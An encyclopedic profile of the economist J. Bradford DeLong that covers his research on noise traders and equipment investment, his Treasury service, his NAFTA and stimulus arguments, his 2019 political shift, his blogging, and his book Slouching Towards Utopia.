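# J. Bradford DeLong: Career, Economic Research, Public Writing and Views on AI

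## Education, university posts and economic research

J. Bradford DeLong, born in Boston in 1960, is an economic historian and macroeconomist at the University of California, Berkeley. Economists know DeLong mostly for research on financial markets and long-run growth, much of it written around 1990 with Lawrence Summers and Andrei Shleifer. General readers are more likely to know DeLong's long-running blog or *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), a history of the world economy from 1870 to 2010. Two early papers account for much of DeLong's academic reputation. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) has 2,370 citations on EconPapers, an index of economics research, and *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth* (1991) has 694.

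All of DeLong's degrees are from Harvard. He received a BA summa cum laude in 1982, an MA in 1984 and a PhD in 1987, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound. His undergraduate subject was social studies, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's profile *Brad DeLong*. His doctorate was in economics, but his thesis, *Returning to the Gold Standard*, was largely history. It dealt with Britain and France in the 1920s, when both countries tied their currencies to gold again after the First World War. Summers supervised the thesis, and the two then became co-authors and, later, colleagues in government.

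DeLong taught at MIT in 1986–87, then at Boston University as an assistant professor, and then at Harvard, where the last post was Danziger Associate Professor. Berkeley appointed DeLong associate professor in 1993, but DeLong worked in Washington as a Treasury official from April of that year until May 1995. The journal record for DeLong and Summers (1993), *How Strongly Do Developing-Economies Benefit from Equipment Investment*, lists both the Treasury and Berkeley as affiliations. *Brad Delong*, a profile from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research foundation, dates DeLong's teaching at Berkeley from 1995, while other biographies give 1993. The earlier date is probably that of the appointment and the later one that of the first classes. DeLong became a full professor in 1997 and is still a professor of economics at Berkeley, according to the publisher's author page, Hachette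 Book Group's *J. Bradford DeLong*.

### Noise traders

The first draft of the noise trader paper, by DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Robert Waldmann, dates from December 1986, before DeLong had his doctorate. (Papers from those years print his name as "De Long".) A noise trader is an investor who trades on mistaken beliefs about an asset's value rather than on information, for example by following a stock-market guru or a pattern in a price chart. Most economists accepted that noise traders existed but doubted that they mattered. Milton Friedman in 1953 and Eugene Fama in 1965 had argued that better-informed investors would trade against them, pushing prices back toward true values and taking the noise traders' money until they dropped out of the market.

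De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, answered with a deliberately simple model. People live for two periods. They choose a portfolio when young, then sell it to the next generation when old and spend the proceeds. The model has two assets, which pay the same certain dividend, r, every period. Anyone can convert a unit of the safe asset into a unit of goods, or the reverse, at any time, so its price is always 1. The other asset is fixed in quantity, and its owners can cash out only by selling to someone else, so its price depends on what the next buyers will pay. Because the dividends are identical, its price would also be 1 if all investors were rational.

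In the model, a share μ of each generation are noise traders, who misjudge next period's price of the second asset by an amount ρ. This error varies from one generation to the next around an average b, with variance σ². A positive b means that noise traders are optimistic on average. The remaining investors, whom the paper calls sophisticated, don't make this error. They know exactly how large it is today, but nobody knows how large it will be in the next generation.

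This is why the sophisticated investors do not fully correct the price. Suppose pessimism has pushed the second asset down to 0.9. An investor can buy it cheaply but has to sell it one period later, when the noise traders may be even more pessimistic and the price may be 0.8. Everyone in the model dislikes risk, to a degree measured by γ, so investors buy less of the asset the more its future price varies. The sophisticated investors therefore bet against the noise traders only up to a point, and some of the mispricing remains. The dividend is certain, so the noise traders are the only source of risk in this market.

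The demands of the young have to add up to the one unit of the asset that exists. Solving for the price in period t gives:

pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − b)/(1 + r) + μb/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

The 1 is the asset's true value. The next term is positive when the current generation of noise traders is more bullish than average, negative when it is less bullish, and zero when its error is average. This is the only term that changes from period to period, so it accounts for all the volatility. The term μb/r is the lasting effect of average optimism, which the authors call "price pressure". The final term, which they describe as the heart of the model, is always subtracted. It is the discount investors demand for the risk that the next generation of noise traders will be bearish, and it grows with risk aversion, the variance of the noise traders' errors and the square of their share of the market.

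In an invented example, r is 10 percent, half of all investors are noise traders, γ is 1, and the average error is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Average optimism then adds 0.10 to the price and the risk discount subtracts about 0.17, leaving an average price of roughly 0.93. The asset therefore sells for less than the safe one, even though it pays the same dividends and half of investors overrate it on average.

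Friedman's other point was that noise traders lose money. In the model, the average return of noise traders minus that of sophisticated investors is:

b − (1 + r)²(b² + σ²)/(2γμσ²)

The first b is positive for optimists, who hold more of the risky asset and so collect more of the reward for bearing its risk. But two effects lower their returns. Optimists bid up the price they have to pay (the b² in the numerator), and they tend to buy just when other noise traders are buying, which is terrible timing (the σ² beside it). Both effects matter less when noise traders are more erratic, because sophisticated investors are then less willing to bet against them (the denominator). The paper describes this by saying that noise traders "create their own space".

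Noise traders earn a higher average return than sophisticated investors only if they are moderately bullish. Pessimists hold too little of the asset, and wild optimists overpay. The asset must also be cheap on average, but that is not enough. With the invented numbers above, noise traders still do worse because they lose more from bad timing than they gain from their larger holdings. Even when their average return is higher, they carry so much more risk that their true expected welfare is lower than that of the sophisticated investors. De Long and colleagues warn that a few could end up very rich while nearly all end up poor.

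Whether noise traders last therefore depends on how newcomers choose a strategy. If newcomers copy whatever made the most money, noise traders either take over or effectively vanish, depending on how numerous they were at the start. If there is also some real uncertainty about dividends, they never die out. If newcomers also allow for risk, noise traders fade away. DeLong and his coauthors preferred the first assumption, arguing that people judge money managers by their returns. That seems a fair description of investors, but the survival result depends heavily on this assumption.

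The two-period life is also a modelling device. In the December 1989 draft, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) compare it to pension funds' reviews of their managers every three years, which can force even a rational investor to care about next year's price. An investor who lived forever could sell the safe asset short, buy the cheaper one, keep the difference and use the dividends from one to cover those owed on the other indefinitely. Sufficiently patient investors would bring the price back to 1.

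DeLong and his co-authors applied the model to several old puzzles. One was why closed-end funds, companies that hold a portfolio of shares and whose own shares trade on the market, usually sell for less than their portfolios are worth. In the model, the discount compensates investors for the risk that opinion about the fund will worsen further. The same reasoning might help to explain why American shares had returned around 8 percent a year over some sixty years while safe bonds had returned around zero, a gap too large for standard theory. Most of these applications account for facts that were already known, but the model also made at least one new prediction, that new closed-end funds would appear in clusters when existing funds sold at a premium. They acknowledged that a more specific account of irrationality would be easier to refute. The paper is best read as a convincing proof that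 Friedman's argument has a flaw, but it does not measure how much that flaw matters in actual markets.

### Equipment investment and growth

The second paper, *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth* (De Long and Summers, 1990), used data to test whether countries that bought more machinery grew faster. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in May 1991. Economic historians had long put machines at the centre of industrialisation, but economists who broke growth down into its sources generally had not. On standard estimates, even doubling the rate of net private investment in the United States would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth. DeLong and Summers suspected that the standard work had gone wrong by lumping machines together with buildings.

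Spending figures alone are a misleading measure of how much machinery a country buys, because the same machine can cost far more, relative to other goods, in one country than in another. DeLong and Summers corrected for this using prices collected by the United Nations International Comparison Project. They combined these with growth figures for 1960 to 1985 from the Penn World Table, a database of national incomes, which gave them data on 61 countries. They put most weight on the 25 whose output per worker in 1960 was above a quarter of the American level, because they distrusted the figures for very poor countries. They counted electrical and non-electrical machinery as "equipment" but left out transport equipment, an exclusion they admitted making partly with hindsight.

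The regression relates each country's annual growth in output per worker to four variables at once. Standard errors, which measure the imprecision of each estimate, are in brackets.

| | 25 more productive countries | All 61 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment investment, share of GDP | 0.337 (0.054) | 0.265 (0.065) |
| Other investment, share of GDP | −0.015 (0.033) | 0.062 (0.035) |
| Gap behind the US in 1960 | 0.030 (0.009) | 0.020 (0.009) |
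| Growth of the labour force | −0.002 (0.146) | −0.031 (0.198) |
| Share of variation explained | 0.66 | 0.29 |

The main finding was that a country that devoted an additional 1 percent of GDP to equipment grew about a third of a percentage point faster each year. An additional 3 percent, a typical difference between countries in the smaller sample, meant 1.02 points more growth a year and 29 percent higher output per worker after 25 years. Other investment, mostly in buildings, had no clear effect in that sample. Japan grew 2.2 points a year faster than the sample's average, after allowing for its starting point and labour force, and its heavy spending on machines accounted for more than four-fifths of the difference.

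No single country drives the result among the 25 countries. In the full sample, the equipment coefficient ranges from 0.21 to 0.31, depending on whether Zambia and Botswana are included. However, the estimate for the 25 countries changes materially when the regression allows for differences between continents. Much of the evidence comes from comparing East Asia with South America, and the association within Europe is not strong.

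Showing that equipment investment and growth were correlated was easier than showing that investment caused growth, since firms in a booming economy buy more machines. DeLong and Summers's best evidence for causation came from prices. If growth had driven investment, the added demand should have raised machine prices, but machines were cheap in the fast-growing countries, as one would expect if low prices encouraged investment and investment raised growth. Equipment investment was also associated with rising output per worker but not with a growing workforce, although either kind of growth should make firms want more machines.

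From this they inferred a return to society of about 30 percent a year, much of which the buyer of the machine does not capture. They reasoned that ordinary theory could not account for so large a coefficient, because even with generous assumptions it predicted a long-run effect little more than half the size. They acknowledged that they had little idea what the missing benefit was.

In *Reassessing the Social Returns to Equipment Investment* (1994), Alan Auerbach, Kevin Hassett and Stephen Oliner criticized DeLong and Summers for rejecting the standard Solow model without formally testing it. In that model, investment earns only its private return, and a country that starts to invest more grows faster only until it reaches its new, higher level of output. Machines also wear out quickly, so they must yield more each year than buildings to be worth buying. The model therefore predicts some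 link between equipment investment and growth. Auerbach, Hassett and Oliner tested it on the same data that DeLong and Summers had used. They found that the link was fully consistent with the Solow model in the rich countries of the OECD, and they called the evidence of excess returns in the full sample "tenuous".

De Long and Summers (1994) published a reply, again titled *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth*, in the same issue of the journal. They had already used new data in De Long and Summers (1992) to address suspicions that they had picked the specification that worked best and that poor countries were driving the result. They estimated the social return to equipment investment at about 20 percent after depreciation. In their 1993 paper on developing economies, they left out the rich countries and still found a very strong association between equipment investment and growth. This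 evidence helps answer the charge that the result was a fluke, but it does less to answer Auerbach, Hassett and Oliner, who questioned what the association meant and had found nothing in the OECD countries that required a hidden social benefit to explain it.

Temple and Voth (1998) later argued that cross-country studies neglect structural change, and that equipment investment and growth may both result from industrialisation. If so, subsidising machines in a country that is not industrialising would raise growth less than expected. The correlation has held up better in these exchanges than the 30 percent estimate.

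### Economic history

The 1991 paper on machinery investment covered the greatest boom on record and left open whether its result would hold in other periods. DeLong's *Productivity and Machinery Investment* followed six economies from 1870 to 1980 and also found a strong association, both between countries and over time. Six economies is a small sample, but the period includes two world wars and the Depression. DeLong also added historical research to his noise trader work. In 1991, he and Shleifer used the prices of closed-end funds to estimate how far the stock market of 1929 had risen above what the shares were worth.

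"Princes and Merchants" (1993), also written with Shleifer, addresses the same question as the equipment papers, why some places grow rich and others do not, but examines political institutions instead of machines. Because there are no national accounts for the Middle Ages, it uses the growth of western European cities between 1000 and 1800 as a proxy for prosperity. It finds that cities grew more slowly under absolutist princes than under governments that merchants could restrain, probably because the princes taxed more heavily.

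### The claim about financial deregulation

The contents of the two papers above do not fit an account of DeLong's career that circulates online, although their dates do. According to that account, two theoretical papers he wrote with Summers in 1990 and 1991 supplied the intellectual basis for the financial deregulation of Summers's time as Treasury Secretary.

The equipment paper contains little theory, and it advises governments to encourage the purchase of machinery through taxes or other incentives. DeLong and Summers wanted such policies to work with markets rather than replace them, and they viewed economies open to trade favorably, but the paper gives no argument for extending these views to looser rules for banks or derivatives.

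The noise trader paper, if anything, supports the case against deregulation, because it disputes the view that speculation corrects itself. De Long and colleagues call the claim that short horizons harm the economy "both coherent and true in our model". They compare the resources that professionals spend on exploiting noise traders to the building of casinos, which is profitable for the owners and probably worth less to everyone else. An earlier version, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987), *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, states more bluntly that the more short-term traders dominate a market, the worse it allocates capital. Rational speculators in the model always steady prices, which could be an argument for regulating them less, but the same four economists undercut that argument in another 1990 paper, on how rational speculation can destabilise prices.

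## Service at the US Treasury and views on economic policy

In April 1993, DeLong joined the Clinton administration as deputy assistant secretary of the Treasury for economic policy. The deputy helps run the office that gives the Treasury Secretary forecasts and economic analysis, such as estimates of how a budget or trade agreement would affect output and jobs. The post is advisory and ranks well below the officials who make an administration's decisions. DeLong reported to Alicia Munnell, the assistant secretary. According to Cato Unbound, he worked on the 1993 budget, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, macroeconomic policy and health care reform.

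The budget shaped the rest of the administration's economic policy. Clinton had campaigned on a middle-class tax cut and more public investment, but gave up most of both to reduce the deficit. DeLong and Eichengreen (2001), in *Between Meltdown and Moral Hazard*, a history of Clinton's international financial policy, explain that a smaller deficit was expected to ease inflationary pressure. The Federal Reserve would then lower interest rates, and cheaper credit would raise private investment and growth. DeLong did not choose this strategy but has defended it ever since. Replying to a critic, the economist Jeff Faux, in *The High Cost of Rubinomics*, DeLong spoke for "those of us who did buy in". The strategy's contribution to the surpluses that followed is disputed. Riedl, in *How Did The Budget Get Balanced In The Late 1990s?*, argues that politicians can't claim all the credit.

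The main decisions on trade came before DeLong arrived. George H. W. Bush had signed NAFTA in 1992, and Clinton had endorsed NAFTA and the Uruguay Round as a candidate. The administration still had to win over Congress, which approved NAFTA in late 1993 after a close and bitter fight. DeLong recalls telling union officials and lobbyists in 1993 that they were putting energy into NAFTA that they never put into more important issues on which both sides agreed.

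Clinton had also set up the health care task force, chaired by Hillary Clinton, in January 1993. Its bill died in Congress the next year. In a post quoted by The American Prospect, DeLong wrote that Hillary Clinton had not managed the process effectively, but that nobody could have while Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser who ran it, was involved. DeLong had watched Magaziner at work, so the account is first-hand, but DeLong had also taken part in the failed effort. In *Why health-care reform failed last time*, DeLong drew the more political lesson that Democratic senators do themselves no good by blocking a Democratic president's sensible proposals.

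### The Mexican rescue

The Mexican peso collapsed during DeLong's last months in Washington. A biography on Project Syndicate, an opinion site, credits DeLong with a role in designing the rescue. The size of that role is hard to judge because Cato Unbound's list of DeLong's duties doesn't include Mexico, and DeLong and Eichengreen attribute much of the inside information in their account to a later Congressional investigation.

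Mexico had kept the peso within a narrow band against the dollar although its prices were rising faster than American ones. By 1994 its current account deficit, which it had to finance from abroad, had reached 8 percent of GDP. An assassin killed the ruling party's presidential candidate in March, and investors grew nervous. To keep them from withdrawing their money, the government replaced ordinary short-term debt with *tesobonos*, securities indexed to the dollar. This made devaluation far more dangerous, because a cheaper peso would increase what the government owed. By December it had about $23 billion of these liabilities and only about $5 billion in reserves, so when it devalued, every investor had a reason to withdraw before the others did.

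Clinton asked Congress for $50 billion in loan guarantees. When Congress resisted, the Treasury drew on its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve for intervening in currency markets, and put together a package of about $40 billion with the International Monetary Fund and other lenders.

In *The Case for Mexico Rescue*, a *Foreign Affairs* article with Christopher DeLong and Sherman Robinson, DeLong (1996) defended the decision, mainly by arguing that Mexico was illiquid, not bankrupt. A rescue loan to a bankrupt country moves the losses to taxpayers, because the country can't repay it. An illiquid country can repay if it gets time, and the article argued that without that time Mexico would have suffered a Great Depression. The repayment fits this diagnosis. According to Brookings, Mexico had returned all $13.5 billion it had drawn from the United States by the end of January 1997, well ahead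 of schedule. Still, Mexican output fell by nearly 10 percent in a year, and DeLong and Eichengreen conceded that the banks were still in disarray years later and that inequality appeared to have jumped.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the rescue would lead governments and investors to expect another one. Early repayment does less to answer this objection, because the harm would appear in the next crisis, in Mexico or elsewhere. DeLong and Eichengreen also raised this concern.

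### NAFTA and manufacturing jobs

DeLong's confidence in NAFTA has varied by country, and by 2006 it had weakened on Mexico. In *Afta Thoughts on NAFTA*, DeLong (2006) reported that Mexican exports had risen from 10 percent of GDP in 1990 to 28 percent, as supporters had hoped. DeLong wrote that anyone who had known in 1995 how fast exports would grow would have predicted an extraordinary success, but average income was barely 15 percent above its level before the agreement. DeLong suspected that poor schooling, crime, corruption and competition from China had held incomes back, and wondered whether Mexico should have put education and infrastructure first.

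DeLong conceded little about NAFTA's effects on the United States. In Equitable Growth's *Was NAFTA a Disasta?* (2014), DeLong estimated that producing the additional imports from Mexico at home would have employed 1.05 million Americans, and that additional exports employed 700,000. This implied a net loss of at most 350,000 jobs out of 140 million, if monetary and fiscal policy would have been the same without NAFTA, which DeLong called "a dicey assumption". Faux had put the loss at 700,000. The Economic Policy Institute's *Brad Delong's Case for NAFTA* replied that DeLong's data were faulty and that, contrary to DeLong's assumption, the export jobs did not pay better.

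In January 2017, days after Donald Trump took office, Vox published an 8,000-word essay on the same subject. DeLong (2017), in *NAFTA and other trade deals have not gutted American manufacturing*, accused politicians of both parties of blaming trade agreements for losses that had other causes. DeLong (2017), in *The Trump Administration's Attitude Toward Trade Is a Problem*, a draft column written two days later, condensed the argument into a breakdown of manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs:

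| Manufacturing's share of jobs | Fall, in percentage points | Cause, according to DeLong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 12% | 18.0 | Rising productivity and limited demand for goods |
| 12% to 9% | 3.0 | Reagan's deficits, an overly strong dollar, tight money |
| 9% to 8.7% | 0.3 | The rise of China |
| 8.7% to 8.6% | 0.1 | NAFTA |

NAFTA thus accounts for about 1/200 of the decline. In a passage that the blog Progress Pond quotes, DeLong described the lost jobs as mostly low-paid ones that the country "did not really want" and said that cheaper imports had left Americans with more to spend. He also admitted that government had failed to properly cushion the people who lost from trade.

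The second row of the table is awkward for DeLong because it includes the strong-dollar policy, which the Clinton Treasury developed while he worked there. Robert Rubin promoted the policy openly after becoming Secretary in 1995, and DeLong and Eichengreen described expectations of a stable or rising dollar as key to Clinton's whole economic strategy. By DeLong's own figures, the policies in that row reduced manufacturing's share thirty times as much as NAFTA did.

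Research on Chinese import competition challenges the third row. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets that were heavily exposed to Chinese imports with those that were less exposed. In January 2017, DeLong reposted Paul Krugman's reading of this work in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2017). Krugman read it as showing a loss of 985,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011 and large, lasting damage to regional economies. Spread over 140 million jobs, the loss is about 0.7 of a percentage point, more than twice what DeLong allowed for China. A 2016 paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, described in the research round-up *How trade impacts American jobs*, put the loss at over 2 million jobs, including jobs outside manufacturing.

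Even 0.7 of a point is small beside a fall of 21.4, and Krugman agreed with DeLong that trade explained little of the long decline. But this conclusion depends heavily on measuring the decline by manufacturing's share, which falls whenever other sectors grow faster, even if no factory closes. The number of manufacturing jobs fell just 12 percent between 1979 and 2000, according to RealClearPolicy's *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018), and then dropped in a way that Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, calls "historically unprecedented". Automation had been under way for decades, so it does not easily explain why the collapse came when it did.

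The Economic Policy Institute's *Brad DeLong is far too lenient on trade policy's role* based its reply on this timing. Between 1997 and 2015, American demand for manufactured goods grew 62 percent and productivity grew 79 percent. By the institute's reckoning, this should have cut manufacturing work by about 17 percent, but hours worked fell by more than 35 percent. The institute attributed the rest of the decline to the growing trade deficit, which it therefore blamed for roughly half of the 5 million manufacturing jobs lost since 1993, though it admitted that the calculation was rough. It agreed with DeLong that signing the agreements had almost certainly not caused the overall loss, and that an overvalued dollar was behind the deficits. But DeLong classed the dollar as macroeconomic policy, a distinction the institute dismissed as semantics because a strong dollar hurts workers through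 trade.

DeLong's claim about NAFTA therefore holds up well, even among critics. In a January 2017 blog post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik wrote that Trump was "absolutely" deluded about NAFTA's overall effect on manufacturing jobs. But he objected that the agreement had redistributed a great deal of income for a small net gain. DeLong answered that scrapping it would redistribute income again, this time at a net loss. That was a good reason to keep NAFTA in 2017, but a weaker reason to have signed it. The Vox essay's broader reassurance about trade is harder to defend, because a national average doesn't show what happened to the towns that competed with China.

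### When stimulus pays for itself

The 1993 budget relied on the Federal Reserve to respond to lower deficits with lower interest rates. By 2012 the Fed had held its short-term rate near zero for more than three years and could hardly cut it further, while unemployment remained high. In *Fiscal Policy in a Depressed Economy* (2012), DeLong and Summers argued that a temporary increase in government spending could improve the public finances in these conditions.

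Their argument uses five quantities. The fiscal multiplier, μ, is the rise in national output for each extra dollar of government spending. The tax share, τ, is the part of each extra dollar of output that returns to the government through higher taxes and lower benefit payments. Hysteresis is lasting damage to an economy's capacity from a temporary slump, for example because people out of work for long periods lose skills and contacts and firms put off investment. It is measured by η, the output lost in every future year for each dollar of output lost now. The other two are the government's interest rate after inflation, r, and the economy's long-run growth rate, g.

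Suppose the government spends an extra dollar. Output rises by μ, and μτ comes back at once in revenue, so the debt grows by only 1 − μτ. The government does not have to repay this debt to keep its finances stable. It only has to stop the debt from growing faster than the economy, which costs (r − g)(1 − μτ) a year. Meanwhile the slump is shallower by μ, so future output is higher by ημ a year and future revenue by ημτ. The stimulus pays for itself if the added revenue covers the annual cost:

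(r − g)(1 − μτ) ≤ ημτ

As long as μτ is below 1, this is the same as:

r ≤ g + ημτ/(1 − μτ)

Take $100 of spending, a multiplier of 1.5, a tax share of one third and hysteresis of 0.01. Output rises by $150, the government recovers $50, and the debt grows by $50. In later years output is $1.50 higher, which yields $0.50 in revenue. With no growth at all, that exactly covers a real interest rate of 1 percent on the new debt. With growth of 2.5 percent, the figure DeLong and Summers use, the stimulus pays for itself at any real rate up to 3.5 percent. If hysteresis is 0.10, the limit rises to about 12.5 percent. (The paper prints 17.5 percent for this case, an arithmetic slip that its own table does not repeat.)

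In June 2012 the Treasury could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of 0.36 percent. This was so far below the growth rate that the condition held even without hysteresis. Hysteresis provides a margin of safety if rates rise and makes stimulus more worthwhile, but the low borrowing rate was the main reason the condition held in 2012.

DeLong and Summers did not extend this case for borrowing to normal times, when the central bank raises interest rates to offset additional spending and the multiplier is small. DeLong could therefore support deficit reduction in 1993 and stimulus in 2012 without contradiction. He and Summers cited estimates of the multiplier from 0.5 to 2.5. The highest, for depressed economies, came from Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Alan Auerbach, who had found the evidence for DeLong's equipment results tenuous. The economist Robert Hall cautioned that Gorodnichenko and Auerbach's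 sample included very few years with interest rates near zero. DeLong and Summers called the data on hysteresis "far from conclusive".

The journal printed comments by Martin Feldstein and Valerie Ramey with the paper. Ramey (2012) compared the two authors, back from government and blogging, to the professional athletes readmitted to the Olympics in the early 1990s. The basketball players won easily, but the skaters lost marks for precision. DeLong later summarised the main objections in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series. Ramey doubted that recessions reduce future capacity. Feldstein thought they could even increase it, by forcing reforms or moving workers out of declining industries. Kenneth Rogoff argued that the interest rate on government debt understates the true cost of borrowing.

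If Ramey was right, η in the formula is zero and stimulus pays for itself only when r is below g, as it was in 2012. If Feldstein was right, η is negative. At −0.01, with the other numbers above, the limit on r drops to 1.5 percent, still well above the Treasury's actual rate, although stimulus would then lower future output and be harder to justify on other grounds. Rogoff challenged the budgetary claim more directly by disputing the low value of r on which it rested.

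### The 2019 change of mind

In early 2019 DeLong wrote on Twitter that centrist Democrats should hand over leadership of the party: "The baton rightly passes to our colleagues on our left." Zack Beauchamp of Vox asked him to explain and published the interview on March 4. DeLong spoke as a "Rubin Democrat", meaning someone who uses markets for social democratic ends, puts growth before redistribution and makes concessions to conservatives so that policies last.

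The last part of this approach had failed. "We were certainly wrong, 100 percent, on the politics," DeLong said. He said Barack Obama had adopted Mitt Romney's health policy and John McCain's climate policy, but neither man had said a good word for him in eight years. DeLong argued that without Republican partners, centrists could no longer build a coalition outward from the middle, and that they should join the left and try to improve its proposals.

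DeLong still supported market methods and called himself "fundamentally a neoliberal shill". He said a well-designed price gives 30 million people a reason to look for solutions, whereas a regulation depends on one clever official. He also thought centrists should keep arguing with the left wherever its policies would do harm. But he held that some market policies are worse without broad support. Cap-and-trade, which limits emissions and lets firms trade permits, had made sense partly as a way to buy off energy companies and win Republican votes. With those votes out of reach, he preferred Medicare-for-all funded by a carbon tax, with rebates for the poor and public investment in green technology.

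DeLong also retreated somewhat on economics. DeLong no longer trusted the Federal Reserve to handle recessions alone, a doubt the 2012 paper had already raised, and had less faith in markets for health care. When reposting the interview as *Hoisted from þe Archives (2019): "Passing þe Baton"*, DeLong added a note at the top correcting Beauchamp's statement that the core reason was political. DeLong wrote that there were three reasons: the politics, the difficulty of carrying out policies, and what the intervening years had taught about the world.

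Many on the left welcomed the admission. Dorf on Law's *Some Welcome Honesty From a Neoliberal Centrist Points the Way Forward* (2019) predicted that it would isolate the establishment Democrats who were fighting the progressive agenda. Robert Borosage (2019), in *The Nation*, used it to suggest judging presidential candidates by whether they had learned the lessons of the Obama years. Kevin Drum was less impressed, writing in Mother Jones' *A Neoliberal Says It's Time for Neoliberals to Pack It In* (2019) that neoliberals had always been social democrats, apart from their hostility to unions, and that DeLong plainly did not intend to give way where the two camps disagreed on policy. DeLong did mean to keep arguing, but had also told Beauchamp that if the left would not listen, its proposals were still far better than Trump's or the status quo.

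## Books, columns and the weblog

By the time of the Vox interview in 2019, DeLong had been arguing with people online for more than twenty years. A speaker's biography for a 2022 MarketWatch event describes him as "too online since at least 1995". The weblog came a little later, and its masthead in DeLong (2021) still read "his personal weblog. Since 1999".

On the newsletter's site, DeLong now files his older material under "TypePad Weblog, 2005-2025", named after the commercial service that hosted it, and "Antedeluvian Internet Writings: 2005 & Before". He probably moved to Substack, which emails posts to readers and lets writers charge for them, in early 2021. An undated notice on the old site, above a post from that February, announced the move "at Least for the Nonce", and another blog, Bottle Rocket Science (2021), reproduces an edition of "Grasping Reality—The SubStack Newsletter"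 from 22 May. The newsletter was called "DeLong's Grasping Reality: Economy in the 2000s & Before" in June 2026, when DeLong (2026) posted *SubStack Is Opening Up to AI*, and "DeLong's Grasping Reality Weblog" by August.

*DeLong's Grasping Reality* had over 48,000 subscribers in April 2026, according to its front page. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress (Ep. 172)*), DeLong said that blogging had been more fun ("I like being a squirrel") but that Substack came with "a rather large tip jar". DeLong also felt morally obliged to help Substack succeed as an alternative to social media that reward people for declaring enemies.

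A typical post opens with a long, abridged quotation from someone else's article, followed by DeLong's comment. Sometimes DeLong revises an estimate in a post. In *Trumpxit & the Likely Undoing of American Exceptionalism*, from about mid-2025, DeLong quotes the economist Ricardo Hausmann, who notes that borrowing since 2000 should have added $576 billion to America's annual net interest payments, but the recorded balance had worsened by only $19 billion. Hausmann attributes the gap to income from ideas, technology and expertise, which he calls "dark matter" because standard trade accounts miss its value. DeLong remarks that the sums do not quite work but accepts the argument. He then raises his estimate of what Donald Trump's tariffs will cost, reasoning that even low tariffs drive firms away if nobody can predict them. The post gives neither the old estimate nor the new one.

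In another post from the same months, DeLong quotes a McKinsey study of 8,300 companies in which fewer than 100 accounted for two-thirds of the group's productivity growth. He had long thought that pioneering firms mattered most because they force competitors to adopt new technology, and he now thought so more strongly. Both revisions went further in a direction he already favoured. DeLong is not always so accommodating in manner. The Hub's *Review of Slouching Towards Utopia* repeats one reviewer's count of at least 11 people whom he had called the "stupidest man alive".

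DeLong also hosts a podcast, *"Hexapodia" Is the Key Insight*, with Noah Smith, the economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion. Its show notes are reading lists, and one includes both a 1969 Soviet handbook, *Leninist Standards of Party Life*, and a science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge. In show notes on China, Smith and DeLong cite two of DeLong's Project Syndicate columns about the rivalry between China and the United States, "What to Do About China?" (June 2019) and "America's Superpower Panic" (August 2019).

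Most of DeLong's books before 2022 were collaborations. Martha Olney joined DeLong for the second edition of the university textbook *Macroeconomics*. DeLong also wrote two books with Stephen Cohen. *The End of Influence* (2010) is about the power the United States stood to lose once other countries had the money, and *Concrete Economics* (2016) argues that American governments since Alexander Hamilton have repeatedly redesigned the economy on practical grounds. With Heather Boushey and Marshall Steinbaum, DeLong edited *After Piketty* (2017), a collection of 22 essays on how economists should bring inequality into their thinking.

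### Slouching Towards Utopia

DeLong's *Slouching Towards Utopia*, published in September 2022, was nearly thirty years in the making. Jacobin's *Brad DeLong's Long March Through the 20th Century* (2024) identifies a forerunner in a review of the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm that DeLong put online in the 1990s. Hobsbawm had written about a "short twentieth century", from the outbreak of war in 1914 to the fall of the Soviet Union in 1991, and so about capitalism's struggle with its rivals. DeLong (2022) instead proposes a long twentieth century, from 1870 to 2010, in which the main event is that most of humanity stopped being desperately poor. The book was a bestseller, and DeLong said in the Niskanen Center's *Slouching Towards Utopia with Brad DeLong* that it had sold about 40,000 copies.

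People had been inventing things for millennia before 1870, but better technology mostly supported more people at the same standard of living. To show this, DeLong builds an index of the world's useful knowledge, including techniques and ways of organising people. A 1 percent rise in average income raises the index by 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in population at constant income raises it by 0.5 percent, because feeding more people from the same land takes some ingenuity. The index is therefore average income times the square root of population, set at 1 in 1870.

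| Year | Index of useful knowledge | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 8000 BCE | 0.04 | |
| 1 | 0.25 | 170 million |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 500 million |
| 1870 | 1 | 1.3 billion |
| 2010 | 21 | 7 billion |

Between the years 1 and 1500, the index rose by a factor of 1.72. Population almost tripled, and the square root of that increase is also about 1.72, so average income did not rise. Between 1500 and 1870, the index more than doubled while population grew 2.6 times. Average income therefore rose 44 percent over those 370 years, or about 0.1 percent a year, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

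DeLong estimates that the index grew about 0.45 percent a year just before 1870 and 2.1 percent a year afterwards, reaching 21.5 times its 1870 level by 2010. (Exactly 2.1 percent would give a factor of about 18, so the rate behind the 21.5 figure must be nearer 2.2 percent.) The world had roughly six times as many people by then, and dividing 21.5 by the square root of six gives DeLong's estimate that average income was 8.8 times what it had been in 1870. An unskilled man in London could buy about 5,000 calories of bread with a day's wages in 1870, and can buy 2.4 million calories of wheat today. About 70 percent of humanity lived on roughly $2 a day or less in 1870, against less than 9 percent now.

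DeLong attributes the change to three things that arrived together. The industrial research laboratory made invention routine work for teams of engineers. The modern corporation could apply the results on a large scale. Globalisation, by which DeLong means cheap ocean and rail transport and the telegraph, let goods and people move to wherever they were worth most.

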